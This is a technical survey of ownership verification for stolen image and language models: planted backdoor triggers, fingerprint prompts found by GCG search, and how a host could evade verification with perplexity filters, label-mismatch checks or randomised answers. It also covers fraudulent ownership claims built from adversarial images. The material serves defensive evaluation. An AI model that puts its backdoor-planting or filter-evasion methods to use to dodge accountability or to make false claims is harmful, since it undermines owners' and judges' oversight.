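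DAWN's fixed threshold of 50% makes these removals look more complete than they are. In one case, a second imitation of a traffic-sign model still gave 18% of about 50 planted labels. An innocent model that matches each label with probability 1/43 would match that many only about once in 400,000 tests. This is strong evidence against a single named client, but not against a client found by searching a million clients' lists.

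### Checking the answer against the image

Changing the label hides the query only from a filter that checks the image alone. The host also sees its model's answer, and "cat" is an unlikely answer for a clear photograph of a dog. DAWN explicitly assumes that a thief has no prior expectation of the answer and accepts it as correct.

Suppose the model labels 93% of ordinary images correctly and gives the secret wrong label for 95% of the queries. A host that knew every correct label could flag all wrong answers, which would catch 95% of the queries and 7% of ordinary inputs. The customers who sent those ordinary inputs would lose nothing, because the model's answers were already wrong. In principle, then, a host could easily tell queries from ordinary inputs by looking at each image together with the model's label, even though the images alone are hard to tell apart.

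In practice, the host has to rely on something weaker, such as a second classifier with 80% accuracy. If the second classifier overrules the stolen one whenever they disagree, the service always returns the second classifier's label, so it is only 80% accurate. This explains why the filter that Puah and colleagues built against relabelled photographs reduced accuracy so much.

A careful host would overrule the stolen model only when the second classifier is very confident. If it is very confident on half of all images, and the two models are equally accurate on that half, the host can block about half of the queries without losing accuracy. The verifier can respond with difficult photographs on which a weak classifier is unsure. But models that were not stolen may then make the same mistakes, and a set of unusually difficult images no longer matches the ordinary distribution.

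Lee and colleagues compare an image with others that share its label, and Namba and Sakuma use a divergence rule. Both methods check the image-label pair without a complete second classifier. The model may no longer return a memorised wrong label once the autoencoder has redrawn the image, but Namba and Sakuma published no detection rates for label change.

Zhu and colleagues extract features from each image with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, then build an Isolation Forest for each class to flag unusual images. This filter lowered the match rate of the reinforced wrong labels to between 36% and 75%, depending on the dataset. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by four to seven points.

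The model's internal activity is less revealing. Szyller and colleagues tested a method that divides the training images of each class into two groups according to activity in the last hidden layer, and treats the smaller group as suspicious. On average it caught 67 of 250 wrongly labelled images (27%) but also discarded 26% of the clean ones, so it did no better than chance. They suggest that the network learns a separate exception for each wrongly labelled image, whereas it can learn one common response to a logo. A thief who trained the copy can run this test because they have the training data. For a single incoming query, the main evidence is the mismatch between the image and the answer.

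### Making the model easier to fool

Wrong labels can also make a model more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Zhu and colleagues argue that memorising any label that conflicts with the main task creates a shortcut, a small change to an image that makes the model give a wrong answer. An attacker can find this change without knowing the owner's secret.

A test on Imagenette used two attacks. In the first, one fixed pattern of at most 200 pixels fooled an unmarked model 2.4% of the time and the model with reinforced wrong labels 12.3% of the time. In the second, the attacker could change up to 50 pixels to suit each image, and the rates were 32.4% and 38.9%. Models with watermarks based on a visible or hidden pattern were fooled much more often, between 71% and 85% of the time.

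Reinforcing the model by training it on adversarially altered queries makes it harder to fool, so changing the labels alone might do more damage. But this model's ordinary accuracy was only 89.8%, compared with 98.3% for the unmarked one, so the wrong labels may not account for the whole difference. In a more direct test, Zhu and colleagues searched for a single pattern that restored the mislabelled images' correct labels when subtracted from them. Adding this pattern to new images caused far more errors than adding random noise.

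Their solution reverses the secret, so that the marked model gives the right answer where other models fail. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, produces images that a person would label easily but classifiers get wrong. The owner trains the marked model to label some of these images correctly and keeps others as controls. The evidence is the difference in accuracy between the two groups, which was close to zero for unmarked models.

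After the CLIP filter, this difference was still between 92% and 94%. Ordinary accuracy on Imagenette was 98.0%, and the 50-pixel attack succeeded only 21.2% of the time, less often than against an unmarked model. The answers also fit the images, so a second classifier should not flag them. But the queries are synthetic, and a host that knew the method could train a detector on pictures from similar generators.

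### Claims against innocent models

Anyone who chooses the queries can choose them dishonestly. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider an accuser who wants to claim ownership of a model that somebody else trained independently. The accuser needs images that many models get wrong in the same way, as adversarial examples often are.

In the experiments, the accuser trains a model of its own and up to ten others. It alters each image until these models tend to give a chosen wrong label, changing each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255. It then registers the images and labels. A timestamp doesn't prevent the fraud, because the accuser needs no knowledge of the model it will later accuse, which may not exist yet.

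The attack worked against all six schemes that Liu and colleagues tested. When they used DAWN's rules to accuse an independent CIFAR-10 model with a different design and different training data, the model matched 69.3% of the labels. This was above the threshold of 38.5%, the average match rate of independent and copied models. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition, matched 68%, above the threshold of 26%.

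They did not test Namba and Sakuma's scheme separately, but they place it in the same family because a judge sees only images, labels and answers. The altered pixels break the rule that images must be unaltered, but a judge without the originals may not notice. An accuser could even follow the rule by searching a large collection for real photographs that most models misclassify in the same way.

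Deriving the labels from a hash slows this fraud but does not stop it. Any change to an image changes its code and therefore its label, so the accuser cannot choose the label first. But the accuser can keep producing images until the computed label matches the one other models give. With ten classes, this takes about ten tries per image, or about 1,000 for a set of 100.

The inverse-backdoor scheme as published makes fraud even easier, because it doesn't check that the computed label is wrong. An accuser could collect ordinary images whose computed labels are correct, like the truck in the example, and every accurate classifier would match them. The theorem about false claims would not apply, because it assumes that the images are independent and these would not be. DAWN has a different weakness, because the coarse summary that keeps its answers consistent also gives more than 88% of the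 adversarial images the same code as their originals, so the accuser can aim for a known label.

The simplest protection is for the judge to run the queries on several independently trained models and reject the claim if their answers also match the labels. This also measures how often innocent models match on these queries. An accuser might copy the judge's models and tailor its queries to pass this check, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or making them expensive. Alternatively, the judge can choose the images and labels before the owner trains the model. This works for label change but not for DAWN, whose images come from clients.

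Model developers can also protect themselves by training on adversarial examples. In one test, this reduced the false match rate from 94.3% to 32.5% but also lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The reduced match rate would still have exceeded the 29% threshold that Liu and colleagues calculated for Adi and colleagues' scheme.

### Fingerprints without a planted label

Two independently trained classifiers make different mistakes even if they are equally accurate, so an owner can identify a model by its natural answers to ordinary photographs. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested this on 1,081 ImageNet classifiers, made from 35 original models by ten kinds of modification such as pruning and JPEG compression of the input.

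In the first setting, the verifier has a copy of every model the host might be using. It records each model's answers to a collection of images and looks for the image that best separates the suspected family from the other models. An image's score is the number of remaining outside models that give the same answer as a family member, averaged over the family. If eight of ten family members answer "wolf" and two "husky", while five outsiders answer "wolf" and 60 "husky", the score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16. The verifier sends the host the image with the lowest score, discards every model whose answer differs from the host's, and repeats.

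When this succeeded, confirming or rejecting a suspected family usually took one query and never more than three. Identifying the family without a prior suspicion took at most five. However, if the service returned only its top label, only about 0.3% of the images could settle the question alone.

The method uses so few queries that a host has little to detect. But a single changed answer makes it rule out the correct model, so a host could defeat it by occasionally altering answers at random.

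For a modified model that the verifier has never seen, Maho and colleagues use a statistical comparison. If the service returns one label, they record for each image whether the suspect (Z) and the original model (Y) were right or wrong. The distance between the models is

D = 1 − I(Z; Y) / min(H(Z), H(Y)).

The entropy H measures how uncertain a result is. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one model's result reduces the uncertainty about the other's. D is 0 when both models are always right or wrong together and 1 when their results are independent. Suppose each model is right on half of the images and their results agree on 90%. The entropy is then 0.693 nats and the mutual information 0.368, so D is 0.47. The verifier sets the threshold low enough to make false accusations rare.

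The images must be neither too easy nor too hard. Every good classifier gets easy images right, which makes unrelated models look alike. On very hard images the answers are close to random, and even a light modification changes them. Maho and colleagues therefore try sets in which the original model is wrong on 50% or 70% of the images, and sets of images chosen because many models disagree on them.

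This choice weakens the concealment slightly. The images are real and the answers are the model's usual ones, but ImageNet classifiers are normally wrong on only 15% to 30% of inputs, so a host might notice a customer whose pictures leave its model unusually uncertain. The host could change the answers to such pictures with little loss of accuracy, since many of those answers would have been wrong anyway.

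Recent fingerprinting methods still mostly use designed inputs. In *LiteGuard*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) jointly adjust each input and a small network that judges the answer until they separate copies of the protected model from independent models. On CIFAR-100, a random copy scored higher than a random independent model with probability 0.936, compared with 0.676 to 0.845 for four earlier methods that also used designed inputs. Nothing in the training objective keeps the inputs close to real photographs, so a host might recognise them as easily as it recognises noise or abstract art.

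## Writing verification prompts for language models

A prompt has less room for a hidden signal than a photograph does. An owner can slightly change thousands of a photograph's colour values without anyone noticing, but a prompt may have only a dozen words, and any reader can see a changed one. A verifier can search for an odd string of text that triggers a recognisable reply, or write a prompt that reads like a customer's and hide the secret elsewhere, such as in the expected answer or in the relation between two messages. The easiest filter for a host to run against either kind of prompt is a perplexity check.

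### How perplexity works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The perplexity of a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next.

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05. Their product is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, and the prompt's perplexity is the fourth root of 2,000, about 6.7. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens. If the last token were a stray piece of a Russian word with probability 0.00001, the perplexity would be about 56, so a single odd token can make a short prompt conspicuous.

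Nasery and colleagues point out that perplexity is the best possible test for one particular question: whether someone drew the tokens at random, with equal probability, or took them from text like that of the scoring model. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a given random string of length n has probability 1/Vⁿ. The logarithm of the ratio between the two explanations is then

n(ln V − ln PPL),

so among prompts of equal length, the ones with the highest perplexity are the likeliest to be random. For any other kind of query, perplexity is only a rule of thumb. It works well against strings that a computer search has produced and is much less informative about fluent sentences.

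### Prompts found by automatic search

Several fingerprinting schemes find their prompts with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that attackers also use to get past a model's safety training. The model's owner chooses a reply and starts with a row of filler tokens. At each step, the search uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacements would make the chosen reply more probable, tries some of them and keeps the best. The search may take a thousand steps.

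This procedure doesn't reward readable text, so it will use half a French word as readily as an English word if that makes the reply more likely. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences, so the search almost never ends on one.

RoFL, a scheme from 2025, starts from random tokens and records the model's reply. It then refines the tokens until the original model and several models derived from it all give that reply. One of its prompts runs together Cyrillic letters, Chinese characters, a piece of French and the word "historical". Nasery and colleagues compared 128 RoFL prompts with messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They measured the perplexity of both with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and it separated the two groups almost perfectly. A filter that refused to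 answer prompts above a perplexity threshold made nearly all the verification queries fail, with minimal loss of performance on four benchmarks. Those benchmarks consist of well-formed questions, so they would show little of any harm to customers who paste in code or garbled text, but the comparison with WildChat covers such customers too.

Another scheme, ProFLingo, searches for a 32-token prefix that makes the model answer an ordinary question incorrectly when placed before it, for example by saying that the sun rises in the north. Although the question itself reads normally, the same filter caught every prompt.

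Adding more ordinary text would lower the score further. If 20 searched tokens have a perplexity of 20,000 and the 80 tokens around them have a perplexity of 30, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 110, which is unremarkable. But the host can score each short stretch of a prompt separately, and the searched part would stand out again.

### When searched prompts pass a filter

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, report a result that seems to contradict this. Their scheme, LLMPrint, also uses GCG. Each prompt is the same instruction, to output a random word from the vocabulary, followed by 20 tokens found by search. For each prompt, the owner picks a pair of words, such as "cat" and "dog", and searches for tokens that make the protected model slightly more likely to begin its reply with one than with the other. The fingerprint is a list of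 300 such preferences, and the verifier checks how many of them a suspected model shares.

The prompts got past two detectors at rates of 95.0% and 80.7%. Those that got through were enough to identify 92.2% of the models that other developers had made by training Llama 3 further, compared with 94.4% without a detector. These figures are for a service that returns only text.

Neither detector was a hard test. The 95.0% is for DataSentinel, which looks for prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model abandon its instructions for someone else's. The 80.7% is for a perplexity filter that used GPT-2, a 2019 model. Hu and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the 99.9th percentile of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, so the threshold depends on the one or two questions with the highest perplexity. The filter caught 19.3% of the verification prompts while flagging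 about 0.1% of exam questions. A host willing to flag more of its customers' prompts would catch more verification prompts.

A host that knew the method could search its traffic for the fixed instruction instead of measuring perplexity. The instruction would appear in 30,000 queries, because the verifier sends each of the 300 prompts 100 times to estimate the preferences from text alone. Hu and colleagues tested attackers who knew the instruction and the search settings and built their own prompts, but those attackers tried to change the model's preferences rather than filter out queries. After these attacks, the verifier could still identify only 16.7% of the copies it had identified before.

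*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also depends on GCG, though its name suggests natural questions. The method starts with a multiple-choice question and records the protected model's answer, say B. It then picks a letter that the model is very unlikely to give, say C, and searches for a prefix that makes the model answer C. The secret is the list of these unlikely letters. Each prompt ends with a short instruction to answer with a single capital letter, so the verifier has no free text to interpret.

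Wu and colleagues accept a prompt only if the prefix decisively changes the model's answer. They measure this change in log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the prefix raises the probability of answer C from 0.02 to 0.95, the log-odds of C rise from −3.89 to 2.94. The prompt's margin is the smaller of the two distances from zero, here 2.94. A larger margin helps the fingerprint survive further training of the model, but a very strong prefix also makes unrelated models more likely to answer C. Wu and colleagues therefore stop the search as soon as the margin is large enough.

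With 20 prompts per protected model, a randomly chosen derived model scored higher than an unrelated one 98.6% of the time, compared with 88.8% for ProFLingo. This result measures how well the prompts tell models apart, not how well they escape detection. The threat model lets the host alter the model, its settings and its output, but assumes the host answers the verifier's prompts as it would anyone else's. The prefix comes from the same kind of search as ProFLingo's, so a perplexity filter is an obvious risk. Wu and colleagues note that a longer prefix may make the prompt less natural.

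### Ordinary questions with secret answers

The simplest natural prompt is a fluent question that customers rarely ask. In Chain&Hash, the owner trains the model to answer such questions with random words, and the secret lies entirely in those answers. The owner also surrounds the questions with random tokens during training, so that the model still gives the secret answer when other text comes before or after the question.

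EditMF, another scheme that Nasery and colleagues examined, plants invented facts instead. The owner makes up an author, a novel and a protagonist, edits the model to link them, and later asks who the novel's protagonist is. Any wording that includes the author and the title works, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat a sentence. The query looks like an ordinary question about books, but a host that checked titles against a library catalogue would find that the novel does not exist.

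Verification questions have to be uncommon, or a customer might set off the secret reply by accident. *Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a natural English trigger phrase set off the reply about 60% of the time when it appeared at the end of a longer sentence. A customer who gets a baffling answer may report it, which gives the host an example of a verification query.

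Even a perfectly natural prompt can be betrayed by the model's overconfident answer.

### A signal spread over two messages

The secret trigger can be a relationship between messages in a conversation instead of the content of a single message. *CTCC* (2025) trains a model to give a fixed reply when a user contradicts an earlier statement. In its example, the user sends two messages that are each ordinary on their own, first "I don't like drinking water" and later "I drank three bottles of water today."

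The owner trains the model on about 2,000 conversations of three kinds. Some contain a contradiction and end with the secret reply. Others begin with the same first message but continue consistently, and the model answers them normally. The rest are unrelated conversations with normal answers. Without the consistent continuations, the model might learn to give the secret reply in response to the first message alone.

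The marked models gave the secret reply to every contradiction in the test, including ones that were not in the training data. They never gave it in 200 natural conversations or on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of instructions for training chatbots. But ordinary instructions seldom contradict each other, so this is weak evidence that the models would not give it to customers who change their minds halfway through a conversation.

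Spreading the signal out also makes it harder to destroy. With 5% of the characters in each prompt randomly deleted, a marked Llama 2 model still gave the secret reply 90.5% of the time, while ProFLingo's success rate fell to 26%. With 10% deleted, the rates were 80.3% and 12%. A host could delete characters from every prompt it receives, but its customers would also get worse replies.

*CTCC* tested concealment only by average perplexity, which a contradiction barely changes because both sentences are fluent. The greater risk is that the model follows a general rule and gives the same strange reply to new contradictions. A host that has read the paper can write its own contradictions, try them on the stolen model and see that reply each time. *CTCC* presents the general rule as an advantage because an owner whose prompts have leaked can write more. Nasery and colleagues recommend that nobody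 should be able to discover a fingerprint by prompting the model, and a general rule with one fixed reply does not meet that standard.

### Passages the model has memorised

In *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025), the owner trains the model on 100 ordinary passages and keeps secret which passages were used. The method uses no trigger or secret reply. In the experiments, the passages came from two news datasets, AG News and XSum. Each verification prompt is one of the training passages or a slightly altered version of it.

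The method turns an attack on privacy into a test of ownership. A model that has memorised a passage assigns it a much higher probability than similar passages with a few words changed. To measure this, the verifier makes five pairs of altered versions, replacing 30% of the tokens with related ones. Let ℓ(x) be the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to passage x, and ℓ̄(x′) the average for the altered versions. The verifier computes

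[ℓ(x) − ℓ̄(x′)] for the suspected model, minus [ℓ(x) − ℓ̄(x′)] for a reference model.

The owner trains the reference model on 1,000 other passages from the same source. Subtracting its result corrects for passages that any model would give a higher probability than their altered versions. If the suspected model's log probabilities are −180 for the original and −260 for the altered versions, and the reference model's are −240 and −265, the score is 80 − 25 = 55.

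At a threshold that misclassified 5% of unseen passages as memorised, the test identified between 97% and 100% of the memorised passages in each of eight marked models. The test requires the service to report the probability its model assigns to input text, so it does not work on services that return only replies.

To a reader, the prompts look like news text. Customers do paste articles into chatbots, though usually with a request to summarise or translate them. Eleven nearly identical versions of each article are more suspicious, and 100 passages produce 1,100 queries. The host could also score each long text with the stolen model, which memorised the passages, and with a public one, then flag texts to which the stolen model gives a surprisingly high probability. This is roughly the owner's own test. The published concealment test does not address this method, since it used only average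 perplexity under two standard models.

### What the published perplexities show

Xu and colleagues scored several kinds of prompt with GPT-2 and with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. *CTCC* gives the same figures for the older schemes and adds its own. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of training instructions that stand in for ordinary inputs. Instructional Fingerprinting, a 2024 scheme, trains a model to respond to specially constructed strings. HashChain is another name for Chain&Hash.

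| Prompts | Average perplexity, GPT-2 | Average perplexity, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 124.18 | 47.72 |
| Dolly | 172.93 | 166.48 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 245.13 | 1,047.94 |
| HashChain | 168.21 | 86.24 |
| EverTracer, AG News | 83.34 | 22.05 |
| EverTracer, XSum | 33.84 | 38.40 |
| CTCC | 73.92 | 79.02 |
| ProFLingo, for Llama 2 | 5,295.87 | 11,249.27 |

ProFLingo's prompts are clearly unnatural. HashChain's average score is between those of Alpaca and Dolly under both scoring models. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a filter would miss HashChain's questions.

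Average perplexity does not show how much two groups of prompts overlap. Nine prompts with a perplexity of 50 and one with 950 average 140, as do ten prompts at 140 each. A filter with a threshold of 500 would catch one prompt in the first group and none in the second. To know whether a filter can separate verification prompts from ordinary ones, a designer has to compare the full distributions, as Nasery and colleagues did for RoFL.

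Queries can also be easy to detect whatever their average perplexity. In the version of Instructional Fingerprinting that Nasery and colleagues tested, every query contains the words "THIS IS A FINGERPRINT MESSAGE", so a host can find the queries with a text search.

A lower perplexity does not always make a prompt safer, because a filter can flag unusually predictable prompts as easily as unusually strange ones. Xu and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign that a prompt is hard to detect, and their XSum passages average 33.84 under GPT-2, about a quarter of Alpaca's figure. Part of the difference probably comes from length, since tokens in a long article have more preceding text to make them predictable than tokens in a short instruction. It would be fairer to compare the passages with articles that customers paste in.

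Perplexity results can change greatly with the scoring model. The Instructional Fingerprinting prompts have about twice Alpaca's average perplexity under GPT-2 and about 22 times under Llama 3. CTCC's conversations score below Alpaca with one model and above it with the other, and the ranking of EverTracer's two sets of news passages reverses. When Nasery and colleagues filtered RoFL prompts made for Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering with GPT-2 caught about 90% of them and filtering with Llama-3.2-1B caught them all. Testing with GPT-2 alone is therefore a weak test, because the host chooses the scoring model and can always use the stolen one.

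The ordinary prompts in the table may also be unlike what customers send. A language model wrote most of Alpaca, while employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly. Under Llama 3, Dolly's average is three and a half times Alpaca's, a wider gap than the one between Alpaca and HashChain. If two collections of harmless instructions differ that much, a prompt that resembles one of them may still look out of place on a particular service.

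### Mixing languages

Cui and colleagues write prompts that mix real words from several languages, because filters catch garbled strings and customers may type common phrases by accident. The owner starts with a sentence in one of twelve languages, such as Bengali, Persian or Swedish, and replaces some of its nouns with equivalents from other languages that are scarce in training data. The owner also borrows some grammar, such as word order or endings, from another language. The owner keeps these combinations and the reply attached to each secret.

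Replacements are chosen by their "semantic density", which is a word's average distance from its nearest neighbours in a numerical map of meanings, divided by the number of tokens it takes up. A word with an average distance of 0.9 that takes up three tokens has a density of 0.30. A foreign equivalent with a distance of 0.8 and two tokens has a density of 0.40, so it replaces the original.

Scarce languages are meant to help the prompts survive retraining. Thieves mostly retrain models on English or Chinese, and Cui and colleagues expected this to leave words from other languages largely untouched. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, retraining on Alpaca pushed about 24 times less strongly on the tokens of the mixed-language prompts than on those of English trigger phrases.

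The mixed-language templates had an average perplexity of 96 and a maximum of 102. In the same test, Alpaca averaged 89, short natural English phrases averaged 153, and garbled strings averaged 1,302. By this measure, the templates looked more natural than the short English phrases.

The narrow range of perplexities that Cui and colleagues present as reassuring could expose the templates. If the templates' perplexities spread as far below their average as above it, they all lie between 90 and 102. Suppose the logarithm of an ordinary prompt's perplexity is normally distributed around ln 89 with a standard deviation of 1. A host that flagged every prompt in that range would then catch all the templates but only about 5% of ordinary prompts. The owner could avoid this by varying the templates more.

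Cui and colleagues also tested language identifiers, which are better suited to filtering these prompts. These small programs guess which language a text is in, and a host could use them to flag mixtures. Two common ones, fastText and CLD3, flagged 37.4% of the bare mixed-language sentences on average. When the owner placed each sentence inside a longer question written mostly in one language, the rate fell to 4.1%, compared with 3.1% for natural questions in the same languages. The scheme has 132 prompts, so a one-point difference is about one prompt.

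That comparison assumes that the service receives questions in those languages. If its customers write almost entirely in English, a question in Bengali with Turkish nouns would be rare even if a language identifier scored it as natural. GPT-2's perplexity scores would also mean little here, since the model was trained mainly on English and splits a single Bengali letter into several tokens. The paper's results for one rival training method also call for caution, because they are identical to two decimal places on models from two different families for each of six kinds of modification.

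### A signal in the shape of the answer

The verifier can also ask the same questions customers ask and look for the secret in how the model phrases its answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme called PROSE that does this with ordinary questions in mathematics or medicine. The secret is a small set of sentence structures that the marked model tends to use in its conclusions.

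They describe these structures with Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to what, but not the wording. "Multiplying 6 by 7 gives 42" and "42 is obtained when 9 is subtracted from 51" both link a calculation to its result, although they share few words. "The answer is 42" mentions no calculation, so its structure is different. The owner's private templates specify such relations in more detail. In medicine, these templates connect clinical evidence to a diagnosis.

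The training works as follows:

1. The owner gives another language model a question and a template, and asks for a full answer whose last sentence fits the template.
2. A program converts that sentence into the notation and compares it with the template. The owner keeps the answer only if the similarity is at least 0.75.
3. The owner trains the protected model on these answers, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions and replies so that the habit stays within the chosen subject.

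To verify a suspected model, the owner asks 100 new questions on the subject, and an automated judge decides whether each conclusion fits a template. An unmarked model sometimes uses such a structure by chance. From tests on unmarked models, Sun and colleagues estimate that this happens in at most 2.95% of answers. To keep the risk of a false claim below 0.001, they set the threshold at

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) = 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.5,

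which they round up to 22 answers. This bound is cautious. If the answers are independent, an exact binomial calculation gives a threshold of only ten. The difference matters when a host filters. If the marked model uses a template in 80% of its answers, about 28 of the 100 questions must get through to reach 22 matches on average, but only about 13 to reach ten.

The test identified the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and condition, which included compression, further training and changes to the input or output text. None of the unmarked models reached the threshold. A student model trained on the marked model's answers also exceeded the threshold, even when only 5% of its training examples came from the chosen subject.

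The verifier can ask mathematical questions like those that customers of a general chatbot often ask. A filter that examines only prompts would have little basis for telling the two apart. The verifier should avoid copying questions from a public benchmark, because the host could look those up.

But the marked model also uses the secret structures when it answers customers, so the host can collect as many examples as it likes. It could then look for a pattern that appears in these answers but not in those of a similar unmarked model. Nasery and colleagues found that this kind of leakage can go further than the owner intended in an earlier scheme, which marks a model's choice of words on one subject, such as health. When they started the model off with common English words unrelated to the subject, close to 35% of the texts it produced showed clear traces of the mark.

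They also warn that a host could work out which subject carries the mark and block every question about it. A service for doctors could not easily refuse medical questions, but a chatbot that sells shoes could do so without losing customers. The owner therefore has to choose a subject that the host's business will depend on, before anyone has stolen the model.

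## Testing whether the queries can be told apart

Before using a set of queries, a verifier can act as the host and try to filter them out. Lee and colleagues argue that in published tests of watermarks, researchers tend to try too few kinds of attack and overlook attacks tailored to the scheme. A test of concealment can also go wrong if it uses an unrealistic sample of ordinary inputs or a threshold that no host would choose.

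### A test in seven steps

1. Collect inputs like those the host's customers send, in the same sizes and formats.
2. Write down what the host knows about the method, the model, its training data and any leaked queries.
3. Build several detectors within those limits. At least one should use the stolen model's answers, and at least one should exploit full knowledge of how the verifier makes its queries.
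4. Divide the data into three parts: one to train the detectors, one to set their thresholds, and one that nobody uses until the end.
5. Set each threshold so that the detector flags a fixed share of ordinary inputs, such as 0.1% or 1%.
6. Measure the detection rate on the unused data and report it with its uncertainty.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for whole sets of queries.

The choice of ordinary inputs in the first step can decide the result. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compared verification prompts and their replies with 1,000 instructions and replies from a test using Alpaca, a mostly machine-written collection. The unmarked Llama 3.1 model answered the Alpaca instructions, and the marked models answered the verification prompts. A real host runs only one model, so a detector in this test could pick up differences between models that no host would see.

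The test should use the verification queries that the verifier will send. In *DeepTracer*, Yang and colleagues make many collages and keep those that work on both the marked model and a simulated copy but fail on an unmarked model. From these, they choose the collages for which the copy is most confident in the secret label. The chosen collages may be easier to detect than a random sample.

### What the host knows

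Li, Wang and Zhu (2022) matched what the host knows to the filters it can build in *Solving the Capsulation Attack against Backdoor-based Deep Neural Network Watermarks*. The generator is the procedure that turns the owner's secret key into queries.

| The host has | Filter it can build |
|---|---|
| The generator and the key | A list of the exact queries |
| The generator but not the key | A fixed rule, or a classifier trained on queries it makes itself |
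| Some leaked queries but no generator | A classifier trained on the leaked queries |
| Neither the generator nor any queries | None |

A host can be in the position the first row describes after the owner has proved its claim once, because the proof reveals the key. The last row is too optimistic, because Namba and Sakuma's autoencoder and the detectors of Lee and colleagues caught many verification queries without having seen any before.

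The host does not know the owner's random choices, so the evaluator should train the detector on queries made with a different key or a separate training run. Training it on queries made with the owner's key would give the detector information the host would not have, unless the test is meant to show what happens after a leak.

A test that doesn't use knowledge of the method can miss a serious weakness. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* used a general-purpose judge not tailored to any scheme. The judge detected the queries and replies of Instructional Fingerprinting but not those of two schemes that use natural text, including the paper's own, which marks the model's choice of words on one subject. Nasery and colleagues attacked this kind of mark by studying ordinary answers, which revealed part of the secret preference for certain short word sequences. The host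 could then suppress the mark without recognising the queries.

Nasery and colleagues measure an attack by the share of verification queries that fail, whether the host filtered the query or tampered with the reply. An evaluator should report this share alongside the rate at which the host detects the queries, since a low detection rate is little use if the host can alter the replies enough to make verification fail without detecting the queries.

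### Setting the threshold

A detector usually produces a score, and the host decides how high the score must be before it flags an input. Li, Wang and Zhu write this decision as Bayes' rule. If p is the share of verification queries in the traffic, the probability that input x is one of them is

P(x | query)·p / [P(x | query)·p + P(x | ordinary)·(1 − p)].

Researchers often train detectors on equal numbers of queries and ordinary inputs, which assumes that half of all inputs are queries (p = 1/2). Suppose the verifier's generator is 20 times as likely as a customer to produce a given picture. The probability that the picture is a query is then about 95% if p is one half, but only about 0.2% if one input in 10,000 is a query. The host will still choose its threshold by how many customers it can tolerate flagging, not by this probability, so the evaluator should do the same.

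A result at some other threshold can be almost meaningless. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) tested watermarks for services that turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Three older schemes verify ownership with texts that contain many trigger words, and a detector caught more than 98% of these texts. For the paper's own scheme, the detector's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was below 4 out of 100 on two of the datasets.

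The test sets were balanced, so flagging texts by coin toss would have given an F1 of about 50, and flagging every text would have given 67. A score below 4 means the detector flagged at most about 4% of the verification texts. The verification texts may have been well hidden, but the score would be just as low if they all fell slightly below the threshold and well above ordinary texts. In that case, a host could catch them all by lowering the threshold.

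The evaluator needs many ordinary inputs to check a low false-positive rate. If a detector flags none of 1,000 ordinary inputs, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 0.3%. Confirming a rate of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs with no flags.

The detection rate is uncertain too. If a filter catches 75 of 100 queries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to about 82%. That range includes 80%, which is roughly the highest detection rate a trigger set of 100 images can tolerate, so this test would not show whether the set is safe.

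That interval accounts only for the random choice of queries. Queries from one marked model share a logo, a key or a training run, so a thousand of them may amount to one trial of the method. The evaluator should mark several models with different secrets and report how much the results vary.

For the last step, each set of verification queries should use one secret, and each ordinary set should come from one customer. A customer's inputs tend to resemble each other, so comparing against a random mixture of many customers' inputs would make the verifier's set look more unusual than it is. The detector can use a set's average score, its highest score and the resemblance between its inputs. Each set counts as one observation, so a detector that flags none of 50 verification sets might still flag up to 6% of verification sets in general.

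### Image similarity

Papers on image queries often report how closely the altered picture resembles the original, using three standard measures:

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference between the colour values. It is measured in decibels, and higher means more alike. Changing every value by one level gives about 48 decibels, and changing every value by four gives about 36.
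- SSIM is the structural similarity index that Li and Zhang used to train their encoder, because pixel error ignores the structure of a picture. Higher means more alike, up to 1.
- LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the features that a trained neural network computes from the two images. Its designers fitted it to people's judgements, and lower means more alike.

All three compare a picture with its original, which the host does not have, so they do not measure what a filter can detect.

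Suppose an owner sets the last bit of every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture to zero. About half of the 3,072 values fall by one level, so the PSNR is about 51 decibels and nobody can see the change. But every value is now even. If the last bits of ordinary photographs are random, only one photograph in 2³⁰⁷² has all even values, so a one-line program could find every query without flagging a customer's picture.

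By contrast, replacing the photograph with a different, unaltered one would make the two pictures score badly on all three measures, even though the new one would be just as ordinary as the old.

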